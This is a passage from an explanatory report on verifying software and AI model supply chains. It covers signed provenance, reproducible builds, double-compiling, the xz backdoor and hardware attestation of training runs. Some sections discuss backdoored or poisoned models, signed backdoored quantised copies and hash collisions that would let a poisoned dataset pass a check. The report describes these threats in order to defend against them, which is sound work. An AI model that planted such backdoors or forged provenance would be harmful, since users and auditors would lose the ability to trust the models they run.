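| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps | A serious flaw in the service itself |

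The levels usefully distinguish a producer's description of its build from a record that the producer's staff would find hard to fake. But a customer who sees "level 3" still has to trust the build service, and no level requires anyone to repeat the build. An intruder who controlled the build service could make it sign a plausible record for a tampered file, much as SolarWinds signed its tampered product.

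Tan and colleagues propose making such records a condition of entry to an AI pipeline. Their "promotion gate" examines each model, dataset or package before it reaches a training or production system. It checks signatures and provenance, scans for malicious code and refuses file formats that can run code on loading. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records the reasons. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no identified signer and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the team also loads the checkpoint in an isolated environment and sees it contact an unexpected address, the gate blocks it.

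They have planned their evaluation but not run it, so there is no estimate yet of how well the gate detects attacks. They intend to test it on a compromised package, on malicious files that other researchers collected from Hugging Face, and on models with planted backdoors. The main measure is coverage, the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules is triggered. The planned count of false alarms on clean models will matter just as much, because few public models are signed, and a gate that quarantined every unsigned model might score well on coverage but be useless in practice.

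### How many releases have signatures, and who checks them

NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, in which the site automatically signed models as people uploaded them and displayed a "signed" status. But Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, and nobody appears to have published a current count of how many are signed.

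Earlier studies found few signatures on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed revisions in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 2.02 million revisions on the site in 2023. About 1,240 of them were signed, and the site marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. These figures predate OMS and cover signatures on individual revisions rather than OMS signatures on whole releases.

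There doesn't seem to be a figure for how many users verify a model's signature either, but the common tools don't make it likely. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of machines. When KServe fetches a model from ordinary online storage, it runs the files without verifying them, and users who want a signature checked have to arrange it themselves. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe compare each download with an expected hash or verify its signature. Hashing needn't slow delivery much, since doing it during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading the files again afterwards added up to 53%.

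Even with this change, a check at download would not detect it if another program with access to the same storage altered the files later. If only the model server restarts, it reloads the stored files without a new check.

Signed provenance is more common for software packages, although the figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest version of each package in four registries and found attestations for between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages. PyPI (2025), the main Python registry, reported attestations on 17% of the year's uploads. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled only packages that release regularly and found provenance on at least one release for 43% of those on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Active projects evidently use attestations more, while the registries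 also contain many packages that nobody maintains.

Maven Central, a registry for Java, requires signatures. In 2023, 97.1% of its files had them, but only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Nearly all the failures came from problems with public keys, such as expired or missing keys. If about 27% of honest files fail verification, a failure can multiply the odds of tampering by at most 3.7 (1/0.27), even if every altered file fails. Users who see that many false alarms will probably learn to ignore them. PyPI (2024) found the same problem with its older signatures, and now rejects attestations that fail verification at upload.

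### Valid signatures on bad files

A match can't reveal tampering that predates the reference copy, so signing protects a model's users only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Google states this condition explicitly.

Software builds have the same weakness. In December 2024 attackers corrupted the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, so the first two malicious versions went out with valid attestations. The attackers then used a stolen upload token to publish two more versions without attestations. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the attestations let responders audit the malicious activity. The attestations did not prevent the tampering, but they linked the first two versions to a source revision and a build run, so responders could compare those versions with the source and see that the malicious code had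 entered during the build.

A missing attestation can also be a warning. Since November 2025, the JavaScript package installer pnpm has had an optional setting that refuses a package version if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier version's. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that use this setting. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of these blocks.

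It would also miss most attacks. Only 17.5% of compromised packages had earlier releases with evidence that a malicious version could lack. Santos-Grueiro examined the attackers' access for 17 malicious releases that the setting would have flagged, and concluded that they could have added the necessary evidence to 15 of them. A rule that reacts to missing evidence therefore works best against attackers who don't know about it.

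An attacker who steals a signing key can make signatures that users cannot tell from genuine ones. A public log limits the damage because the owner can list all the signatures made under its identity and pick out the false ones. Without a log or another trustworthy record of when each signature was made, the owner may have to withdraw the key and find another way to vouch for everything it signed.

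Many people who run models on their own computers download a *quantised* copy rather than the developer's file. Somebody, often a volunteer, has made this copy by storing each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen. A 140-gigabyte model shrinks to around 40 gigabytes, and its hash can't match anything the developer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature from whoever made the copy wouldn't solve this, because a dishonest quantiser can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. A user can connect the copy to the original only by repeating the conversion.

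### The GNU file server, 2003

The GNU project produces much of the basic software on Linux systems. In August 2003 the Free Software Foundation, which supports the project, announced that an intruder had taken full control of the server that distributed its source code. The intruder got in during March, soon after a flaw in the Linux kernel was published and before a fix was available, and nobody noticed until late July. For about four months the intruder could have replaced any program on the server, and many people would have compiled and run the altered version.

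The Foundation thought that the intruder mainly wanted to collect passwords and attack other machines. That was a reason to think the source code was less likely to have been altered, but the staff didn't rely on it. They compared the hash of each source file on the server with a hash they had reason to trust, and reported finding no altered source code. They also published a signed list of the hashes of the files they had cleared, with their reasons for trusting each hash.

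Only backups from before March were independent of the intruder, since later ones might contain files that the intruder had already altered. For files uploaded since early 2003, the staff therefore needed a hash from another source, such as the program's maintainer. They kept files offline until they could vouch for them. The claim was unusually easy to assess because a reader could look up a particular program and see the basis for the Foundation's confidence in it. Afterwards, the project began requiring maintainers to sign their uploads.

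The comparison used MD5, an older hash method. Since 2004, researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, which helps an attacker who writes both files. But the GNU intruder would have had to write a malicious file with the same hash as somebody else's existing program, and there is still no practical way to do that with MD5. The Foundation's result therefore still holds, provided the attacker had no hand in writing the original files.

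### The Linux kernel, 2003 and 2011

In November 2003, a few months after the GNU break-in, a routine comparison with a reference copy exposed an attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. The kernel's developers kept their main source code in one system and a public copy in another. The comparison found two lines in the public copy that were not in the main one and had no record of approval. The lines looked like an ordinary error check, but they would have let any user of a machine take full control of it. Someone reading the code could easily have overlooked them, but the comparison could detect them without anyone understanding what they did.

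By 2011 the developers had moved to git, a system in which each computer that works on the project normally holds the full history. Git identifies each revision by a hash computed, in simplified form, as

revision hash = H(hash of all files, hash of the previous revision, author, date, message)

As in the hash chains that protect logs, changing one character in a revision from 2008 would change the hash of every later revision.

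On 28 August 2011 the administrators of kernel.org, the main distribution site for the Linux kernel, discovered that an intruder had taken full control of some of its servers. The intruder had altered the login programs and recorded users' sessions. The administrators said they believed the source code was unaffected and were checking it. They noted that the hashes of nearly 40,000 source files also existed on the computers of several thousand developers and other users. If the intruder had rewritten old revisions, a developer's next exchange with the server would have shown a mismatch. A revision added to Linus Torvalds's own repository on the server would normally have made his next upload fail, because his local copy would have lacked it.

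The release archives, the compressed files that many users downloaded, had weaker protection. Kernel.org had signed them automatically with its own key. After the break-in, it revoked the key and said that attackers had almost certainly obtained it. Users could still check an archive by unpacking it and comparing the files with the same revision in a developer's copy of the repository. Since the break-in, the developers responsible for each release have signed the archives with their personal keys.

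| | Independent of the compromised machine | Not independent |
|---|---|---|
| GNU, 2003 | Backups from before March; hashes that maintainers had kept elsewhere | Backups from after the break-in |
| Kernel.org, 2011 | Complete copies of the repository on developers' own computers | Automatic signatures on release archives; mirror sites that copied from the server |

The security company ESET reported in 2024 that intruders had been on kernel.org servers at various times between 2009 and 2011, much longer than the administrators had first believed. This hardly weakens the evidence about older code, because many developers had copies from before 2009 and the hashes tied those revisions to the current ones. It matters more for new code, because someone with a developer's stolen password could have submitted a malicious revision by the normal route, and every copy of the repository would then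 have contained it with a matching hash. Only people reading the new revisions, or a developer noticing a revision under their name that they hadn't written, could have caught it.

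## Rebuilding software from source

If an intruder was already on the build machine when it produced a program, there may be no clean copy to compare the program with. But investigators can make one by building the program again from its source code on another machine. If the result has the same hash as the published file, the first machine didn't add anything that the second one left out. Comparing the two builds can expose an implant on the build machine, like the one at SolarWinds.

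The method requires a *reproducible build*, meaning that the same source code, build instructions and environment always produce the same bytes. The environment includes the exact versions of the compiler and every library the build uses. An AI developer could rebuild its training software this way, or repeat the conversion that made a quantised copy of a model, though a training run is much harder to repeat exactly.

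### Why two honest builds differ

Many programs contain a line such as "built on 12 March". Anyone who rebuilds one on 13 March gets a different file, and its hash will be as different as if an attacker had added a backdoor. Other details of the build can have the same effect:

| Cause | How it changes the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The program displays its build date, or an archive stores the time of each file inside it | Give every build the same fixed date |
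| File order | The build tool processes files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the names first |
| Paths | Error messages include the folder where the build ran, such as /home/anna/project | Strip the folder name, or always use the same folder |
| Parallelism | Several processor cores work at once, and the tool writes their results in the order they finish | Write the results in a fixed order |
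| Machine details | The file records the operating system's version or the number of cores | Leave them out |
| Random values | The tool gives each build a new identifier | Compute the identifier from the contents |

Programmers can fix most of these once they know about them. For example, many build tools look for a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH and use the date it contains instead of today's. To find the cause of a mismatch, programmers can use diffoscope, which unpacks both files layer by layer and shows the differences in readable form.

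### Comparing independent rebuilds

Debian, a widely used Linux system, publishes tens of thousands of packages. For each build, its machines write a .buildinfo file that lists the exact versions of the tools and libraries they used. Debian's developers designed these files in 2014. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, likens them to the "bills of materials" that software companies now produce. A rebuilder installs the listed versions, builds the package from its source and compares the result with the package Debian distributes.

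The public service reproduce.debian.net continuously monitors the official package repositories and tries to reproduce what they contain, according to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work. Debian users can also install a tool that looks up the reproducibility status of every package on their computer, as van Baal-Ilić announced in 2025.

*Free software activities in October 2025* (Lamb, 2025) describes the aim as having several outside parties agree on whether anyone compromised a build. The strength of their agreement as evidence depends on what they share. Suppose Debian and two rebuilders each have a 1% chance of using a machine that an attacker controls. To make all three produce the same compromised build, the attacker has to control all three machines and make the same change on each. If the risks are independent, the chance of this is at most one in a million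 (0.01³).

But suppose all three use the same copy of a compiler, and there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody has corrupted it. Then the chance that all three produce the same tampered file is about one in a thousand, and adding a hundred more rebuilders with the same compiler wouldn't reduce it. Sharing a compiler is hard to avoid, because a different one would normally produce different bytes. Rebuilders can more easily use separate machines, staff and network connections, which protects against an intruder on one build server but not against a corrupted compiler like Thompson's.

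### How many packages rebuild exactly

Reproducible Builds also tests Debian by building each package twice, deliberately changing conditions such as the date and machine name between builds. On 24 June 2026, the project listed 36,485 packages (95.4%) in "forky", the version of Debian then in preparation, as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Another 1,256 (3.3%) built successfully but gave different files, and 353 (0.9%) didn't build. The test doesn't compare either result with the file Debian distributes, so it can't replace the checks at reproduce.debian.net.

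Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the software that moves packages into "testing", the branch that becomes the next release, now blocks new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce. It also blocks an update if the old version was reproducible and the new one isn't. Rudra (2026), in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, dates the change to 9 May 2026. The rule doesn't remove packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds, only 2.0% of forky packages gave different files in the double-build test in October 2025, before the rule took effect, so those figures don't yet show an improvement.

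Debian has strict quality rules, and some people in the industry doubted that larger and looser collections could do as well. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested this on nixpkgs, the package collection for the Nix package manager. Each Nix package has a recipe that lists its exact inputs, and the build runs in a sandbox that hides everything else on the machine. This removes some of the usual causes of differences between builds.

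Researchers rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of a software project's package collection, taken about four months apart from July 2017 to April 2023. They compared each result with the file that the project's own build machines had originally produced, up to seven years earlier. More than 99% of the packages still built. Depending on the snapshot, between 69% and 91% were identical bit for bit, apart from a sharp drop in 2020, and the rate generally rose over time. In the last snapshot, about 9.4% were not identical.

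The rates varied greatly by programming language. Perl packages stayed above 98% throughout, while Haskell packages stayed around 60%. Python packages rose from 28% in December 2017 to 98% in April 2023, with a drop to 6% in June 2020 along the way. The researchers traced the drop to an update of pip, Python's package installer, that changed how it translated files into a form that runs faster.

The researchers also tried to explain the mismatches automatically, by running diffoscope on the files that differed and searching its output for four known causes. They found build dates by searching for "2024", since all of the rebuilds and none of the original builds took place that year. Dates appeared in 14.8% of the packages that differed, environment settings and build identifiers in 2.2% each, and details of the operating system in 1.3%. Together, the four causes accounted for only 19.7% of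 these packages, and the rest had no automatic explanation.

Malka and colleagues measured repeatability and did not look for tampering. Their design would also have missed some kinds of tampering, because they downloaded each package's compiler, libraries and source code from the project's own store. If an attacker had corrupted a compiler there, both the original build and the rebuild would have used it.

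They argue that the technique is now practical for large collections but that users can't yet benefit much. For that, independent builders would have to publish signed hashes of their results, and package installers would have to check that enough of these agree before accepting a download. With few exceptions, this infrastructure did not exist when they wrote. Since then, *Lila* (2026), by Julien Malka and Arnout Engelen, has described a decentralised way to monitor reproducibility in Nix. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that openSUSE, another Linux system, has added verification support to its build service.

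### A match is worth more than a mismatch

Suppose that attackers have altered one package in 10,000 during its build and that a rebuild exposes every such change. If 3.3% of honest packages also differ when rebuilt, as in Debian's double-build test, then 10,000 packages produce about 330 false alarms and one real one. A mismatch alone raises the probability of tampering from 0.01% to only about 0.3%. At the 9.4% rate in the last Nix snapshot, the probability would be about 0.1%.

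A match can be much stronger evidence. If a tampered build has a 1% chance of still matching, because the rebuilder's machine has the same corruption, and an untampered build has a 96.7% chance of matching, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.967, or about 0.01. A customer who started with a 5% probability of tampering during the build could lower it to about 0.05%.

A mismatch is more informative when the package's history is known. Malka and colleagues found that only about 0.6% of packages went from reproducible to unreproducible between one snapshot and the next, excluding the 2020 collapse. A new mismatch in a package that has matched for years can therefore multiply the odds of tampering by more than 100. Another mismatch in a package that has never matched is almost no evidence of tampering, so a careful attacker would choose such a package. This is a good argument for Debian's rule, which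 keeps the number of such packages from growing.

A difference between the files, such as a date, may matter even if it seems harmless. David A. Wheeler, whose work on compilers is discussed next, warns that it is extremely difficult to show that a difference has no effect when an adversary may have designed it. Fixing the build until the files are identical takes longer, but it removes the need to judge whether any difference is harmless.

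A mismatch can also have an important cause other than tampering. Reproducible Builds (2025) describes a mismatch that led developers to a problem in the security policies of AppArmor, which restricts what programs may do on Linux. Software can also change after it is built. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal, so a difference between the store's copy and a rebuild did not necessarily come from Signal's build machines.

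### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Rebuilding a compiler like Thompson's with itself reproduces the same corrupt file. Compiling its source once with an unrelated compiler doesn't give a file that can be checked byte for byte against the original, because two compilers translate the same source into different bytes. In a short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested using the resulting compiler to compile the source a second time and comparing that output with the original. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed the idea in detail, proved that it works under stated assumptions and tested it on real compilers.

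Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its published source code, and T a different compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, the supplier made A by compiling s with the suspect compiler itself.

| Step | Compiler that runs | What it compiles | Result if A is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | s | Identical to A |
| Stage 1 | T | s | Different bytes from A, but the same behaviour |
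| Stage 2 | The result of stage 1 | s | Identical to A |

The second stage works because a compiler's output depends on its behaviour, not on its own bytes. Wheeler gives the example of a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. Similarly, A and the result of stage 1 are two translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way. Both should produce the same file when they compile s, and if A has not been tampered with, that file is A.

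If A contains Thompson's changes, it passes the preliminary check, because it inserts the changes into the copy of itself that it compiles. But A never runs in the two main stages, so it can't insert them there. Stage 2 therefore produces a clean compiler, which doesn't match A.

If the supplier used an older version to compile A, stage 1 has to compile that version's source instead. The preliminary check is still useful as a control, because if A can't reproduce itself under the recorded conditions, the two stages can't reproduce it either.

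#### What the proof assumes

Wheeler proved two results about this comparison. First, if stage 2 matches A, then A does what its source code specifies, provided that T translates the source correctly and the source describes a compiler that would translate itself correctly. Second, stage 2 will always match A if, in addition, the compiler is deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, and A was built from the claimed source by the claimed process. If the files differ, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the test doesn't identify which.

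Everything else in the test also has to be trusted, including the operating system, the program that compares the files, and the way the tester obtained A and s. Wheeler calls a component "trusted" if there is justified confidence that it hides nothing that would affect this test. T could therefore contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't act when T compiles s.

The tester can increase this confidence by choosing a compiler T that an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted in the same way. T could come from a separate company, or be so old that nobody could have prepared it for the compiler being tested. It can be very slow, since it only has to compile one program. In a 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler compared the resulting evidence to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, and noted that repeating the test with more compilers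 strengthens that evidence.

A match shows that nothing is hidden from someone who reads the source code, but someone still has to read it. Checking only some releases is also risky. Wheeler describes an attacker who puts malicious code in the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If the supplier compiles version 3 with version 2, the new binary can inherit the attack even though its source is clean. Examining only versions 1 and 3 would miss the malicious code in version 2's source, so he recommends repeating the test for every release.

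#### What happened in the demonstrations

Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, using GCC, the much larger GNU compiler, as T. The files didn't match. After much work, he found a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers, and two unused bytes that tcc wrote to the file without setting their values. Neither was malicious. Once he corrected for both, the files were identical.

The second demonstration used two Lisp compilers by another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupt. Both could reproduce themselves, and both correctly compiled a program that computes factorials. The result of double-compiling matched the correct binary but not the corrupt one. The difference between the files also revealed the attack, because it contained code that looked for a login program and treated it differently from other programs.

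Finally, Wheeler tested GCC itself, using a compiler from Intel as T. He had hoped to check a copy that came with Fedora, a Linux system, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough information for him to recreate it. He built a new copy instead, choosing an old version, 3.0.4, because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile the newer versions he tried. The first comparison failed even after he had fixed known problems such as the folder name that GCC stores in its binaries. GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, had reused one library from an earlier stage instead of compiling it again. When he forced the process to rebuild the library, the result matched bit for bit.

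This shows that the method can handle a large industrial compiler, but it isn't evidence about the copies of GCC that people were using, since Wheeler had built the one he tested. The test also left out the assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program. An attacker could hide changes there too. Wheeler caught only one attack, in Goerigk's compiler, and he already knew it was there. Harmless mismatches took far more of his effort, as they do in ordinary rebuilding.

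### Starting from 357 bytes

Double-compiling needs a second compiler, which is itself a large binary built with another compiler. *Bootstrapping* avoids this by building the first compiler from a program small enough to check by hand. In 2023, the free Linux system Guix traced a graph of more than 22,000 package builds back to a 357-byte program, according to the project's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*.

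The program, called hex0, converts each pair of typed characters into one byte. For example, its source contains the pair 58, with a comment explaining that this is the instruction for fetching the number of arguments. Hex0 ignores the comment and writes a single byte. A patient person can therefore check the binary against its source without a compiler, so Guix treats the binary as source code.

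Hex0 then builds a slightly more capable version of itself, and each new tool builds a better one until there is a simple C compiler. That compiler builds a larger one called Mes, which builds a modified tcc. Tcc then builds a version of GCC old enough for it to compile, and that version is used to build newer ones. No one has to accept a compiler that they can't trace back to readable source.

In 2023, there was still one large exception, a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes that Guix used to run the first steps. It was some 70,000 times the size of hex0. The method also depends on trusting the existing Linux kernel and the processor that the builds run on. At that time, it worked only on PC-type processors.

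Such a chain is hard work to maintain because new software tends to depend on other new software. Since 2013, compiling GCC has required a compiler for C++, a more complex language than C, and since 2018, building a basic library that almost every Linux program uses has required Python. Guix therefore has to keep older versions usable as intermediate steps. A complete chain also contains a lot of source code, and if an attacker adds malicious code to it, that code will be compiled into the finished system.

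### What rebuilding would have missed in xz

That is close to what happened with xz, a compression program that many Linux systems use to unpack source code. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan made legitimate contributions for about three years and gained the right to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor.

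Jia Tan had hidden the malicious machine code in the project's public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. The code did nothing there because the instructions that activated it were only in the downloadable release archive, which Jia Tan prepared and signed. An altered build file in the archive extracted the hidden code and added it to the xz library. On systems such as Debian and Fedora, the program that handles remote logins loads that library indirectly, so the holder of a particular key could run any command on an affected machine.

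Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, discovered the xz backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins on some of his Debian machines were taking half a second longer than usual. A rebuild wouldn't have exposed it, because many Linux systems compiled xz from the release archive, and anyone who repeated the build from that archive would have included the backdoor too. Malka found that xz was reproducible in all 17 of the Nix snapshots that he and his colleagues had tested, so honest rebuilders could all have produced the same malicious file. Double-compiling wouldn't have helped either, because the backdoor came from the files in the archive and the compiler was working correctly.

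Comparing the archive with the repository can reveal tampering, but a tool that flagged every difference would raise many false alarms, because legitimate archives often differ from their repositories. The maintainer of curl, a popular download tool, considers this a feature, because it lets him include ready-made manual pages and configuration scripts that users would otherwise have to generate.

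Malka proposed building the program once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Extra manual pages in the source don't affect the compiled library, so they no longer cause a false alarm. He tried this on NixOS, the Nix-based operating system, which had also distributed the bad version of xz. NixOS had used the archive because it builds xz very early, before it has the tools to generate the configuration scripts. Those tools themselves depend on xz.

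The two libraries were identical whether Malka used a clean version of xz or the malicious one. The backdoor targeted Debian and Fedora, and its installation script checked for signs of these systems before doing anything, so it had never been active on NixOS. When Malka set one variable that the script checked for, the libraries differed. The one from the archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained a function that analysts had already linked to the backdoor.

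The comparison can therefore expose an altered archive, but only in an environment where the alteration takes effect. In February 2024 it would have found nothing on NixOS but could probably have shown a difference on Debian. The second build also uses source code that the suspect xz unpacked, so a more elaborate attack could in principle corrupt both results. Malka thinks this would be extremely hard.

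The database project PostgreSQL instead makes its release archives reproducible, so anyone can generate an archive from the repository and compare it with the official one. This comparison would expose an archive like Jia Tan's on any system, whether or not the backdoor was active there. But each project has to adopt the practice itself, and a dishonest maintainer has no reason to. Jia Tan could also have put the altered build file in the public repository, where more people might have read it. Both of Malka's builds would then have contained the backdoor, and the archive would have passed PostgreSQL's check because it matched the repository.

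## Hardware reports of what was run

A training run is hard to repeat exactly, so a developer may instead collect evidence during the original run by having the machine's hardware sign a statement of what software it loaded. This statement, called an attestation, can show that a server started with the approved training program and not an altered one, provided that the hardware is sound and nobody can forge its signature.

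The signature has to come from hardware because the machine's operator, or an intruder, may control all the software. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a customer who wants a host to run a program in a protected environment because the customer doesn't trust the host. For the same reason, the customer can't rely on the host's word that it has done so.

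### Measured boot

When a server starts, small pieces of software load larger ones. The firmware, which is built into the circuit board, starts a boot loader, which starts the operating system. In a measured boot, each piece hashes the next one before running it. It sends the hash, called a measurement, to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip has registers that software can't set directly. Software can only ask the chip to update a register by the rule

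new value = H(old value, measurement)

where H is a hash function, as in the hash chains that protect logs. Suppose an intruder has altered the boot loader. With one register and invented hashes, cut to four characters, the result might be:

| About to run | Measurement | Register after a normal start | Register with the altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 0000 | 0000 |
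| Firmware | 41c8 | 9d3e | 9d3e |
| Boot loader | 7ab2 (altered version: e610) | 05f7 | c84a |
| Operating system | 2f90 | b163 | 37dd |

The firmware measured the altered boot loader before running it, so the register had already changed when the intruder's code took control. That code can send false measurements for whatever it loads next. But to bring the register to b163, it would have to find a measurement that hashes to that value, and nobody knows a practical way to do this. Restarting the machine resets the register, but then the firmware measures the boot loader again. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so anyone relying on the register has to assume that this firmware is sound. Manufacturers usually store it where ordinary updates can't change it.

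To check the machine remotely, a verifier sends it a new random number. The chip signs the register values together with this number, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks that the key has a certificate from a known manufacturer, that the signature is valid and covers the new number, and that the registers hold the expected values. Without the random number, an intruder could save a signed report, alter the boot loader and keep sending the old report.

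The expected values can come from the software's publisher, or from a verifier who rebuilds the software and hashes the result. They change with every legitimate update, so a verifier with outdated values gets false alarms. The machine can also send a list of everything it measured. If recomputing the register from this list gives the signed value, the list is accurate, and the verifier can use it to see which component differs from the expected values.

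The verifier also has to act on the result. A developer could, for example, release the key that decrypts its training data only to machines that pass. *Attestation in the age of AI*, by the Trusted Computing Group (the industry body behind the TPM standard), points out that storing attestations in a log that nobody checks does nothing for security.

### Protected environments on processors and GPUs

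A measured boot gives little protection against an intruder who gains administrator rights after startup, because an administrator can usually read and change any program's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's memory that even the administrator's software can't read or change. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip, such as Microsoft, from the company that secures it, such as Intel, and from the customer who controls the data.

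Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report containing that hash. Under TDX, software inside the virtual machine can add later measurements using the same rule as a TPM.

AI models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), which a report from the main processor doesn't cover. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can sign its own report and exchange encrypted data with a protected virtual machine. The verifier has to check both reports and confirm that they come from the same machine.

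### Attested training

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, notes that an auditor can't normally be sure which inputs produced a model's weights, because training seldom produces the same weights twice, even with the same inputs. AICert, a tool from Mithril Security, uses a TPM to link the weights to the inputs.

According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert rents a cloud machine, starts it from a fixed disk image and measures the software as it loads. It then records hashes of the training inputs in one register, trains the model, and records hashes of the results in another. It also records the server's certificate so that a user can confirm that the report belongs to the server they are connected to. Otherwise, a server that had been tampered with could forward a report from a clean machine. Finally, the cloud provider supplies a signed copy of all the registers.

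A user can check that the expected software ran, and can compare the recorded hashes with those of the model and of any inputs they can obtain. This comparison would reveal an edit to the weight file after training. But Mithril Security acknowledges that the record doesn't show whether the code and data were any good, so somebody has to examine them separately.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* calls the result "irrefutable proof of model provenance", which is too strong because users still have to trust the cloud provider and AICert's own software. Users following the documentation also compare some inputs by SHA-1, an older hash method with the same weakness as MD5, so a dishonest builder might prepare a clean dataset and a poisoned one with the same hash. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* describes the tool as a proof of concept for fine-tuning (training an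 existing model further). The existing model's hash doesn't show how that model was trained.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), developed mainly at Intel Labs, proposes attesting every step from raw data to a deployed model. Each step runs in a TEE, where a program hashes the step's inputs and outputs and signs a record of them with a key generated in the TEE. The record also includes the hashes of the records for the step's inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. A transparency log stores the records and the expected hashes.

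A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the expected ones. It then checks that each step ran on the expected software, and finally follows the chain as far back as its policy requires. If someone edited a checkpoint between two steps, its hash would no longer match the record of the step that produced it. The verifier would also detect an omitted step or one that an unauthorised machine carried out.

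Spoczynski and colleagues tested the Atlas prototype, which uses Intel TDX, by fine-tuning two fairly small kinds of language model. In preliminary tests it added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing the records, which is much less than repeating the run would add. The tests measured speed, not whether Atlas detects planted changes, so the case that it would detect tampering rests on its design. The prototype also puts the verifier in the same component that collects the evidence, so a real deployment would need an independent one. The prototype's reports don't cover the GPU, and its threat model excludes physical attacks.

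*PAL*M* (2026) addresses the GPU gap with a system that runs on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. It also tracks the integrity of large datasets with a hash that doesn't depend on the order of the examples, which is useful because training programs usually shuffle them. The system can attest to properties of a confidential model or dataset, so an outsider could check a claim about the data without receiving a copy, which AICert's plain hashes don't allow.

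*AIBoMGen* (2026) instead uses a training platform as a neutral observer that records the inputs, settings and outputs of each job and signs the record. Users don't have to rely on the model's developer for an honest record, but they do have to trust whoever runs the platform.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation to protect a service that runs finished models. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone can send it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the measurements of each software release are put in a public, append-only log. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can read it. An intruder who started a server with altered software therefore could not read requests without also forging the attestation report or adding the altered version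 to the log.

Unlike the signatures on most downloaded models, this check doesn't depend on users verifying anything themselves. Outside researchers can also download the software images, compare them with the log and run a slightly modified version on a Mac. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging it, so researchers may not discover a malicious release until it has handled requests for months. Apple's list of what it publishes includes the operating system, applications and other executable files, but not the model's weights.

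In the original service, Apple designed the phone, the server chips and the software, and also ran the servers. Trail of Bits' review of the announcement, *PCC* (2024), praised the design but argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys. Someone who controlled those keys could certify a false description of a machine, and the phone couldn't detect it. Apple tries to address this with evidence from outside the chips. It photographs server components at high resolution before sealing each machine, and has an unaffiliated observer monitor the checks when the machines arrive. It has also commissioned an independent audit of the system that prepares servers for use.

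In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that these servers use Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so forging one vendor's reports wouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in the fleet. InfoQ (2026) sees these measures as a sign that Apple has little trust in the infrastructure it rents. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the software beneath the virtual machines, so outsiders can inspect that too. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

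### Forged reports

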